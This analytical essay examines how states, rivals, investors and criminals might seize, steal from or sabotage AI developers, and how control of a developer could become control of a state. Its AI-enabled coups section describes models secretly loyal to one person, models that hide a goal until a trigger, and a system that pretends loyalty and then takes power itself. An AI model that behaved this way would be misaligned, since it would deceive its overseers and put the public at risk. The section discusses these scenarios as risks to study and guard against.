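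A government's chance of success improves when it can try several laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once to create risks for Anthropic and its customers. If each of two laws had an independent 50% chance of surviving in court, at least one would survive 75% of the time. War also makes judges more cautious. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court described the harm to Anthropic as relatively contained and was reluctant to manage how the Department of War obtained AI during an active conflict.

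But the government did not get what it had first asked for, since Anthropic kept both restrictions. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but it took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The capacity effect helped Anthropic, because it could afford to lose government business and pay for two lawsuits. A developer that depended on military contracts might have given in.

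The dispute gives mixed evidence on the prize effect. Hegseth wanted Claude because it was good, but he also said he had many other suppliers, which reduced the value of compelling any one of them. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Amodei and White House officials then held talks about working together, and government agencies reportedly began using the model. In this case a more valuable model led to bargaining, though a court order had already blocked some of the government's harsher options.

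### Public stakes and public control

In June 2026, news outlets reported that senior officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits (Adam Thierer, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, R Street Institute, 2026). A person familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership, according to CoinGape. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026), which would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's later valuation of $1.25 trillion.

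Officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. In an interview with TIME, Trump rejected nationalising the leading developers but said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

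The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for a passive stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on its board. That year it also acquired a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which entitles it to almost none of the profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June, which would give the government a controlling stake in AI companies. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion. At that value, an annual dividend of 5% would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American.

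Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business. In an earlier article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also called for the public to have as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block harmful decisions.

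A fund that held half of a company's shares would not always have half of the votes. Anthropic's Class A shares carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so a fund with half of those shares would have about a quarter of the votes. The bill would have to override Anthropic's voting rules to give the public an equal say. According to TAG24, the bill has virtually no chance of passing Congress.

If it did pass, it would create a new target for seizure, because a faction that won over four of the seven commissioners could vote the public's shares in every large American AI company at once. The bipartisan list and Senate confirmation would make this harder, but a president with a loyal Congress could still do it legally.

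A passive stake would give the state less reason to nationalise a developer, because it would raise S. The federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax. A 5% stake would also entitle it to 5% of the rest, for a total of about 25%, while a 50% stake would give it a total of about 60%. As with the oil companies, nationalisation would then pay off in the long run only if the government, running the developer alone, could earn more than that fraction of what the company would have earned.

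In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) bases the case for public ownership on fairness and legitimacy. Developers benefit from public research, energy and contracts, so the public should get something back. The companies could benefit too, because giving up a stake of a few per cent may cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash thinks outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies, but argues that nationalisation has already begun through subsidies, public stakes, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes.

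Kalash also sees risks in a government owning part of a developer. The government may hesitate to investigate the company, might rescue it at public expense if it fails, and could use its stake to influence the models' outputs. He would therefore put the shares in a separate fund with limited or no voting rights, keep them away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and give the companies no immunity from competition or liability law.

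Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects both full nationalisation and the "soft" kind, in which the government takes stakes in companies and shares their profits. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that if the government co-owned AI companies, officials would end up choosing which firms and technologies deserve support. He would address the risks of AI with general regulations and spread its benefits with broad taxes. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is like a referee with a stake in one of the teams, which he said creates many problems. By Cato's count, the federal government had stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, and DeHaven said it had acquired them without approval from Congress.

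Kalash's safeguards would address much of this criticism if governments kept to them. But a state that promises not to vote its shares can later change the rules. The promise is more credible if breaking it requires a new law. Thierer's preferred taxes would raise S in much the same way as a passive stake, without giving officials votes they could misuse.

### Why a foreign state would steal or sabotage

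A foreign government can rarely control a developer that operates in another country. Its orders have no force there, and sending troops would mean war with the host state. It might take over a local subsidiary, as happened with Nexperia in China, but American developers keep most of their staff and research at home. Otherwise, it can steal a copy of the developer's technology or sabotage the developer, though sabotage would only hurt its rival.

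Sabotage can be worthwhile even if the saboteur keeps none of the prize. Let H be the harm that a foreign state would suffer if its rival used advanced AI to dominate it, and q the chance of that happening if nobody interferes. Let p be the chance that sabotage prevents it, C the cost of the operation and R the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if

p·q·H > C + R.

The retained share, r, does not appear. Suppose H is 1,000, q is 20% and p is 50%, so sabotage prevents an expected harm of 100. If C is 10 and R is 50, the state attacks. If the state thinks q, the chance of domination, is only 10%, the benefit falls to 50 and it does not attack.

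This makes sabotage especially sensitive to the perceived value of AI. The more a developer's host state could do with its models, the larger H is for everyone that state might threaten. Many of the obstacles that protect a developer from seizure do not protect it from sabotage. Staff who would quit under a new owner, or chips that stop working without a licence, make the developer less valuable to a seizer, but a saboteur wants it to stop working anyway. The host state can instead build spare capacity, threaten retaliation or make other countries less afraid of its success, for example by sharing the benefits of AI. However, a much weaker rival might not trust it to keep sharing them.

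### Would states sabotage a project close to dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a country nears superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to attack it first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They reason that the country might keep control of its AI and dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The attacks could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

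Hendrycks and his co-authors think such attacks would be relatively easy, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend. Each great power could then stop the others' projects, and knowing this would deter all of them from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they recommend building data centres away from cities, agreeing on how conflicts would escalate and letting states check on one another's projects. They also oppose a secretive American crash programme to build superintelligence, which would be meant to make an attack impossible but could provoke one.

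Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project has to strike first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would have to guess at a rival's progress. Spies and satellites can count data centres and measure their power use, but a better algorithm might bring a breakthrough without changing either. A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a project that posed no threat. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts the aim of deterrence but argues that it needs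 a clear line, and that others must be able to see a project crossing it in time to act.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that states could treat the automation of AI research as the line. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this line may be hard to identify. Claude led a growing share of Anthropic's research that year, but outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish it, and nobody can say how large a share should count as crossing the line.

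Sabotage may also only delay a project. If the project in the example above recovered from a successful attack four times out of five, sabotage would prevent an expected harm of only 20 and would no longer be worthwhile. But a state that was also racing to build advanced AI might value a delay of a few months, especially if it thought it could catch up in that time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue convincingly that states have a motive for sabotage, but less convincingly that fear of sabotage will keep the peace. Deterrence fails if the attacker expects to escape blame or if the developer's host state does not believe the threat, and both are more likely when attacks are covert.

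### Thefts and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Theft cases from these years mostly involve technical knowledge, access to models, and chips. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied documents about Google's AI supercomputers while building a business in China.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and of training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Foreign buyers have also acquired chips by deception. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least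 $160 million of Nvidia's AI chips.

In each case the thieves wanted something useful and did not try to control the developer. This fits the attempt condition, since copying takes few people, and the victim's staff, landlords and government cannot resist it until someone notices. However, the record is biased because it includes only thefts that someone detected and made public, and a state that had secretly copied a leading model's weights would have good reason to hide it.

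The clearest examples of physical attacks on data centres come from the Iran war of 2026. In March, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings, cut off power and interrupted customers' services. In April, an Iranian military spokesman threatened Stargate UAE, a large site under construction in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI plans to use.

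Iran could not have captured or used any of these sites, so r was zero, but it attacked them anyway. The attacks are weak evidence for the theory of Hendrycks and his co-authors, because the Amazon sites were ordinary cloud data centres and Iran was hitting many kinds of target in countries allied with its enemy. They do show that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, and that those in the Gulf are more exposed than those in Pennsylvania.

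### Rival companies, investors and criminals

A rival AI developer would be better placed than most seizers to use what it seized, because it already has chips, researchers and customers. But it can get much of the same value by agreement. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work. A month later Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made a coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Meta's payment was about 1% of Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading.

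Hiring a competitor's staff also appeals to a rival because it weakens the competitor while strengthening the rival. It carries little risk of prison, though the competitor may sue over trade secrets. A hostile takeover is much harder. OpenAI's board refused Musk's bid, and Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else. Competition authorities might also block a merger between two leading developers, even if both wanted it.

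Investors usually lose money from a fight for control, so they have little reason to start one while a developer is doing well. That changes if the developer runs out of money, because creditors of a bankrupt company can end up owning it through the courts. Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years. If its revenue collapsed, landlords and lenders could gain influence that they now lack because of its share structure. A fall in V would then cause the change of control, the opposite of the prize effect.

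Criminals have almost no use for a whole developer, because they could not keep its staff, serve its customers openly or survive a long police siege. Extortion suits them better because, like sabotage, it does not require them to keep any of the developer's assets. If a gang can credibly threaten $500 million of damage, the developer might prefer to pay $20 million, even though the gang could never have earned that much by using the assets it attacked.

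The prize effect is direct in extortion, since a more valuable developer has more to lose and can afford a larger ransom. But extortion over stolen files has a commitment problem: a gang cannot prove it has deleted its copies, so a developer that pays may face the same demand again. Extortion over an interrupted service is easier to settle, because the developer can see whether the service has returned.

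### Which outsiders give most cause for concern

The host state is the outsider most likely to gain lasting control of an AI developer, and it would probably use orders, contracts and vetoes before trying to take ownership. In 2026 the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms and tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. When it defended these actions in court, it lost on the broadest measures and won on a narrower one. These events justify concern about partial control, but they also show that independent courts and a developer's wealth can limit it.

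Theft by foreign states and companies is more common than seizure, and a rise in the value of AI will probably encourage it, but it leaves the developer's leadership in place. There are far fewer recorded cases of sabotage. It deserves attention mainly because the motive for it grows as AI becomes more decisive, and many of the things that make a developer hard to seize don't protect it from sabotage. There is little evidence that rivals, investors or criminals will try to take over a leading developer by force while they have easier ways to profit from it.

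The risk from the host state would rise most if one developer moved far ahead of the rest. Hegseth could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic refused him. A government with only one supplier would value control of it much more and lose much more by accepting a refusal.

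## How capturing a state differs from capturing a developer

A state is harder to seize than an AI developer but easier to keep. Anyone who seized a developer would still be subject to judges, police and a legislature that could take it back. Courts can bind both a developer and the government, as they did when Anthropic sued the US government in 2026. But someone who seized the state would control the police and perhaps the courts, so usually nobody else in the country could reverse the seizure.

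### The two prizes

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in its 2025 financial year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year and spends more than half of it on compute. A government can also change the law to raise more money, and it commands an army. Because a government can give orders to developers on its territory, whoever captures a state gains part of what they would gain by capturing those developers.

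| | AI developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| What control yields | Models, revenue and the use of compute | Taxes, lawmaking, police and army |
| Who can undo a seizure | The host state's courts, police and legislature | Foreign armies, mass resistance or another coup |
| Cost of failure | Anything from a lost board seat to prison | Prison, exile or death |
| Can someone buy control lawfully? | Yes, if those in control agree to sell | No, though money can buy influence |
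| Who can leave | Staff, customers and suppliers | Some people and some money |

Some seizures of states collapse later. In 1994 the United States sent troops to Haiti to restore a president whom the army had overthrown three years earlier. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, told Filan that soldiers who had taken power in Ghana handed it back because discontent was so widespread. But no foreign army could restore an overthrown government in the United States, and Davidson thinks a ruler with powerful enough AI might not need the cooperation that Ghana's soldiers lacked.

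The possibility of reversal makes seizing a developer less attractive, but a faction may still prefer it to seizing a state. Suppose a faction has a 60% chance of gaining control of a developer, but the host state reverses seven in ten such seizures. Its chance of keeping the developer is then only 18%. If the developer is worth 100, and the faction would keep half of that value by succeeding and lose 5 if the attempt failed or was reversed, the attempt is worth 9 − 4.1, or about 5. Suppose the faction also has a 10% chance of taking a state worth 1,000, and would keep four fifths of that value by succeeding and lose 100 by failing. That attempt is worth 80 − 90, or −10, so the faction prefers the developer.

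If the faction's chance of taking the state rises from 10% to 20%, that attempt is worth 80. The same rise in its chance of taking the developer would add less than 2 to the value of trying. Anything that makes a state slightly easier to seize could therefore greatly strengthen the motive to try.

Failing to capture a state usually has much worse consequences than failing to capture a developer. In September 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison for plotting to stay in power after losing an election. Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman lost their board seats when he returned. Anyone who used force against a developer would also risk prison, but most contests for control of companies are lawful.

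Winning an election gives someone lawful control of a state, but only for a few years and within limits. Davidson distinguishes military coups, in which officers replace the government, from executive coups, in which a head of state removes those limits one by one. He argues that mature democracies resist military coups well and executive coups less well, and gives Venezuela as the clearest case of a healthy democracy that a leader gradually dismantled. A leader who attempts an executive coup starts with lawful authority over the army, the tax system and the developers.

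### Buying influence over a state

In state capture, private firms or people shape a state's laws and decisions for their own gain while the government stays in office. Seizing the state means replacing those who govern or freeing them from the limits on their power. In *Seize the state, seize the day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann studied capture in the former communist countries, where governments were handing out state property and writing new laws at the same time. They distinguished firms that capture the state by paying to have rules written in their favour from administrative corruption, which means paying an official to bend an existing rule.

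Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* draws on interviews in late 1999 with managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Most countries contributed 125 to 150 firms, and Russia contributed 550. Interviewers asked whether private payments to influence parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly and significantly affected the firm. The share of firms in each country that said yes was the measure of how captured that country was. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

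Hellman and Kaufmann told a South African inquiry in *State Capture in Transition* that captor firms in highly captured countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. In countries with little capture, captor firms' payments brought them few advantages.

The capture that produced these gains harmed other firms. Firms in the highly captured countries grew, on average, at less than half the rate of firms elsewhere in the region. Together, the two growth figures suggest that a captor firm did roughly as well as an ordinary firm in a country with little capture, so much of what it bought was protection from damage that capture had caused.

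The survey can't prove that the payments caused the growth, because firms that were already growing fast had more money for bribes. In a later study, *The performance of politically connected firms in South East Europe* (2021), Bartlett instead concluded from surveys and case studies that political connections tended to harm a firm's performance. One explanation is that politicians there had captured the firms. The World Bank's *State Capture Analysis* also warns that evidence on the economic costs of capture remains limited.

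Capture can be legal. Kaufmann has since argued in a piece for the non-profit R4D that captors can use their influence to legalise what they do. A 2004 survey of firms in 104 countries found little capture in Scandinavia but much more in the United States. Hellman and Kaufmann report that in rich countries ordinary bribery was fairly rare, while capture, including its nearly legal forms, was common. GSDRC's *Is state capture coming to the United States* raises this concern about Elon Musk, who also controls xAI, and his influence on the 2024 election campaign.

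For a developer's leaders, capture is an alternative to a coup, just as stealing a model is an alternative to taking over the company. If they can already get the rules they want, S is high and they have less to gain from a coup, which would also put everything they have at risk.

But a firm that captures a state doesn't command the police, so its gains last only while the government tolerates them. Hellman and Kaufmann quote Vladimir Putin telling Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that they had themselves formed "this very state". Three years later the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man. The state-owned company Rosneft later acquired the main production unit of his oil company, Yukos.

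### Share prices and secret coup plans

Companies can also profit when someone else overthrows a government. Dube, Kaplan and Naidu measured this with share prices in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*. They studied attempts by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to replace a government that had expropriated a listed multinational, including only those with declassified planning documents. Five qualified: Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954, Congo in 1960 and 1961, Cuba in 1961 and Chile in 1973.

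The documents gave the dates of 22 secret events, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel a plan. If nobody outside government knew of them, share prices should not have moved in response. Dube and colleagues compared each company's returns after these dates with the returns predicted from the wider market's movements. They also adjusted for exposure, the value of the property the company had lost divided by its total market value.

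On average, a secret approval would have raised the shares of a fully expropriated company by 9.4% within four days and 13.4% within 16. The actual companies had lost only part of their property, so their shares rose less. United Fruit, for example, had lost property in Guatemala worth about 15% of its market value, and its shares rose by about 2.4% in the four days after an approval.

| Country | Rise in the four days after an approval | Total rise from approvals and coup |
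|---|---|---|
| Congo | 22.7% | 34% |
| Guatemala | 16.5% | 77% |
| Iran | 7.4% | 57% |
| Chile | 1.7% (could be chance) | 14% |
| Cuba | −1.4% (could be chance) | The invasion failed |

*All figures are for a company that had lost property equal to its whole market value.*

The total for Guatemala means that investors valued the change of government at about 77 cents for each dollar of property taken. United Fruit had lost about $78 million, so its gain was about $60 million. Dube and colleagues write that companies always got back all or part of their property after a successful coup. In Iran, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company ended up with 40% of the consortium that took over the oil industry.

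Several checks support the claim that secret information leaked. When officials cancelled a plan, shares in a fully expropriated company fell by 11.7% within four days. The effect disappeared when Dube and colleagues moved the dates forward or back by five to 40 days, and shares in similar companies that had not been expropriated did not react. In the successful coups, about three quarters of the total gain came from approvals, so shareholders had received much of the benefit before the government fell.

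The study shows that companies had a financial motive for the coups, but not that this motive caused them. Dube and colleagues could not identify the traders or tell how far money, rather than the Cold War, motivated US officials. Companies did lobby, and the telephone company ITT, whose board included a former CIA director, offered the agency $1 million to overthrow Chile's government. But none of these companies could overthrow a government by itself, so each needed a state to do it.

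### The East India Company

The English East India Company had its own army. Its royal charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of England's trade with Asia, and it hired soldiers to guard its trading posts. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after secretly agreeing to put one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, on the throne. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early 19th century the company had roughly 200,000 troops.

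Britain took control of the East India Company gradually. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a government loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million but limited its dividends and began to regulate how it ruled. A 1784 law created a government board to supervise the company's political decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its right to trade at all in 1833. Many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year Parliament transferred its territories and army to the Crown.

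The company did not use its army to resist. Its troops were months from London by sea, while its directors, its shareholders and much of their wealth were within reach of British courts. Its charter also needed regular renewal. Parliament gave shareholders a financial reason to comply as well. It guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year from 1833 until the government redeemed their stock in 1874 at twice its face value.

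So the company could seize weaker states abroad but could not hold out against its own state. It did have influence at home, where men who had grown rich in India bought seats in Parliament, which may help explain why the takeover took 85 years. An AI developer would be in a different position if its models ran the home state's ministries and weapons, because its means of power would be in the capital instead of months away by sea.

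### How control of a developer might become control of a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest account of this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at skills useful for taking power, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years of 2025. They worry most about people who already hold high positions: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

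Even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay an order and workers can strike. Capable AI could replace these people, which leads to the first of the report's three risk factors, singular loyalty. The leader of an institution might openly insist that its AI systems put the leader's orders first. A head of state could claim this right as commander-in-chief, and a chief executive could say that extra ethical limits slow the staff down.

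A second risk factor is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but actually serves one person. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a certain condition arises. Davidson and colleagues say that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that building it into a leading model unnoticed would currently be very difficult. They expect hiding a secret loyalty to become easier when AI does most of the research, because few people will then see how the next model is developed.

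The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. The most dangerous abilities will probably never be sold to the public, and security rules may keep them from most employees too. A chief executive or senior official could demand an exemption, and might then have far better advice and research than everyone who is supposed to check their power.

Each factor makes the others worse. Systems that openly obey one executive could make later systems secretly loyal to that executive, and exclusive access could make it harder for anyone else to detect that loyalty. If the army and ministries later bought systems descended from these models, the executive could extend control from the company to the state without another fight.

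Automation would mean that a developer's staff and a state's soldiers could no longer block a takeover by refusing to cooperate, but it also gives human allies a reason not to help. Davidson and colleagues note that a new ruler could replace even their closest supporters with AI. Supporters who foresaw this would not trust any promise of a reward, and the same commitment problem causes bargains over companies to fail.

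Davidson and colleagues argue that the danger exists whether or not developers learn to control their systems' goals. If a system only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a time, until the system took power for itself.

They recommend rules against helping with coups, independent audits for hidden loyalties, security that also applies to senior executives, and wider sharing of information and access. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Some are harder to remove, such as contract terms that a government can't change alone. They also think that many leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so even imperfect protections could prevent most attempts. The attempt condition supports this, because someone in a comfortable position needs good odds to justify the risk.

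### Why one central project raises the risk

In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Such a project might bring the leading developers together under government direction. A faction that captured it would then have both the best models and official authority.

Davidson and colleagues give three reasons this would make a coup more likely. First, nobody outside the project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and any AI systems that helped with the check might have the same loyalties. Second, the project would have no competitors and so less reason to sell or share its best models. Third, the army and government would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden flaw could affect every AI system they used.

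A single centralised project would have no domestic rival to race against, could spend more on safety and might guard its model weights better against foreign spies. Davidson and colleagues would still accept centralisation only if other risks made it necessary. In that case, they favour a partnership with private companies over nationalisation. They also want several organisations to sell access to the models, and legislators, courts and, ideally, allied countries to provide oversight.

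### Rivals, unautomated armies and a state that acts first

Several developers had models of similar ability in late 2026, but this protects against a coup only if one developer's models wouldn't be enough to carry it out. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of ending up with models secretly loyal to one person. A state with a single supplier then faces a 5% risk. With five independent suppliers, the risk falls to about 0.1% if a coup would need the models of at least three, but rises to 23% if the models of any one would be enough.

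Small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, and Davidson told Filan that the same could be true of automated forces. Rival developers' systems would therefore protect a state only if they resisted an illegal takeover instead of waiting for others to settle it. Davidson and colleagues also expect rising costs to reduce the number of developers, and the first to automate its research might pull far ahead of the rest.

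A second objection is that armies still consist mostly of people. Davidson and colleagues accept that singular and secret loyalties become dangerous to a state only when AI has important jobs in its government and army. Davidson told Filan that US soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, so a president would be very unlikely to get their help in a coup. This makes the danger small for now, but it may grow because fear of falling behind a rival encourages armies to automate quickly. In 2026 the US defence department was already pressing Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

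The strongest protection may be the state's ability to act first. It can arrest a developer's leaders or cut off a data centre's power long before the company has any force of its own, just as Parliament could act against the East India Company's directors in London. But the state has to know about the danger, and it may not, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. The threat of state action can also give leaders who expect to lose control, like the fictional chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a reason to seize power sooner. The state's power to act also offers no protection if the plotter is the head of state.

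Given these objections, a company is unlikely to carry out a coup with the AI of late 2026. The objections apply less to an executive coup, because a head of state who uses AI to weaken courts and elections already has soldiers and doesn't need to own a developer.

### Which target a faction would choose first

Control of a developer is worth more to someone who also wants the state. In the earlier example, an attempt on the state is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 11%, so a faction with a 5% chance would not try. If controlling a developer raised that chance to 20%, the attempt would be worth 80, and the faction would value the developer by that much more. If it raised the chance only to 10%, the faction still would not try, and the developer would have only its ordinary value to them. Better AI might therefore do little to strengthen this motive for years and then strengthen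 it a lot.

A faction would try to capture the developer before the state if its members already worked for the developer, the developer was far ahead of its rivals, and the government depended on the developer's models without understanding them. This would be much harder for an outsider, because the host state would probably intervene before the outsider could use the models against it.

Capturing the state first suits a head of state or a group of senior officers. It becomes more attractive when several developers are equally capable, because capturing one company would not give a faction a decisive lead, whereas controlling the government would let it give orders to all of them. The faction would still need the developers' staff to cooperate, at least until AI could do their work.

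A faction might also try to capture a state and a developer at once, through a centralized AI project or an alliance between a head of state and a developer's leader. The allies would have complementary powers, but once they had won, the head of state could arrest the developer's leader, and the developer might have made the state's AI systems obey it instead. Each ally would have reason to turn on the other first, so such an alliance might be hard to form and dangerous for both.

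### Countries that import their AI

Most countries have no leading developer to capture, so a local faction would have to take the state first. It would inherit the government's contracts with foreign AI companies, but those companies could stop serving it. A new regime that depended on imported AI for its police and tax collection could then lose much of the power it had seized. Iran similarly lost most of its oil income after it nationalized its oil industry in 1951 and foreign buyers boycotted its oil.

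The supplier and its home state would then have some of the power over the regime that a host state has over a developer, and they could use it to reverse or support a coup. The share-price evidence gives some reason for concern, because companies profited when the CIA helped overthrow governments that had taken their property. A foreign developer might likewise prefer rulers who offered it cheap electricity, minerals or a monopoly.

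Legal protections at home don't necessarily apply abroad. The ban on mass surveillance that Anthropic defended in 2026 covered Americans. A company could obey every US law while selling a foreign government the means to watch its opponents.

Freely downloadable models would weaken the supplier's control. A government with enough chips could keep running such a model even if its maker objected, and neither the company nor its home state could switch it off. This would protect an elected government from foreign pressure, but it would also shield a usurper from foreign sanctions.

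*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A country would have bargaining power if foreigners relied on a data centre there.
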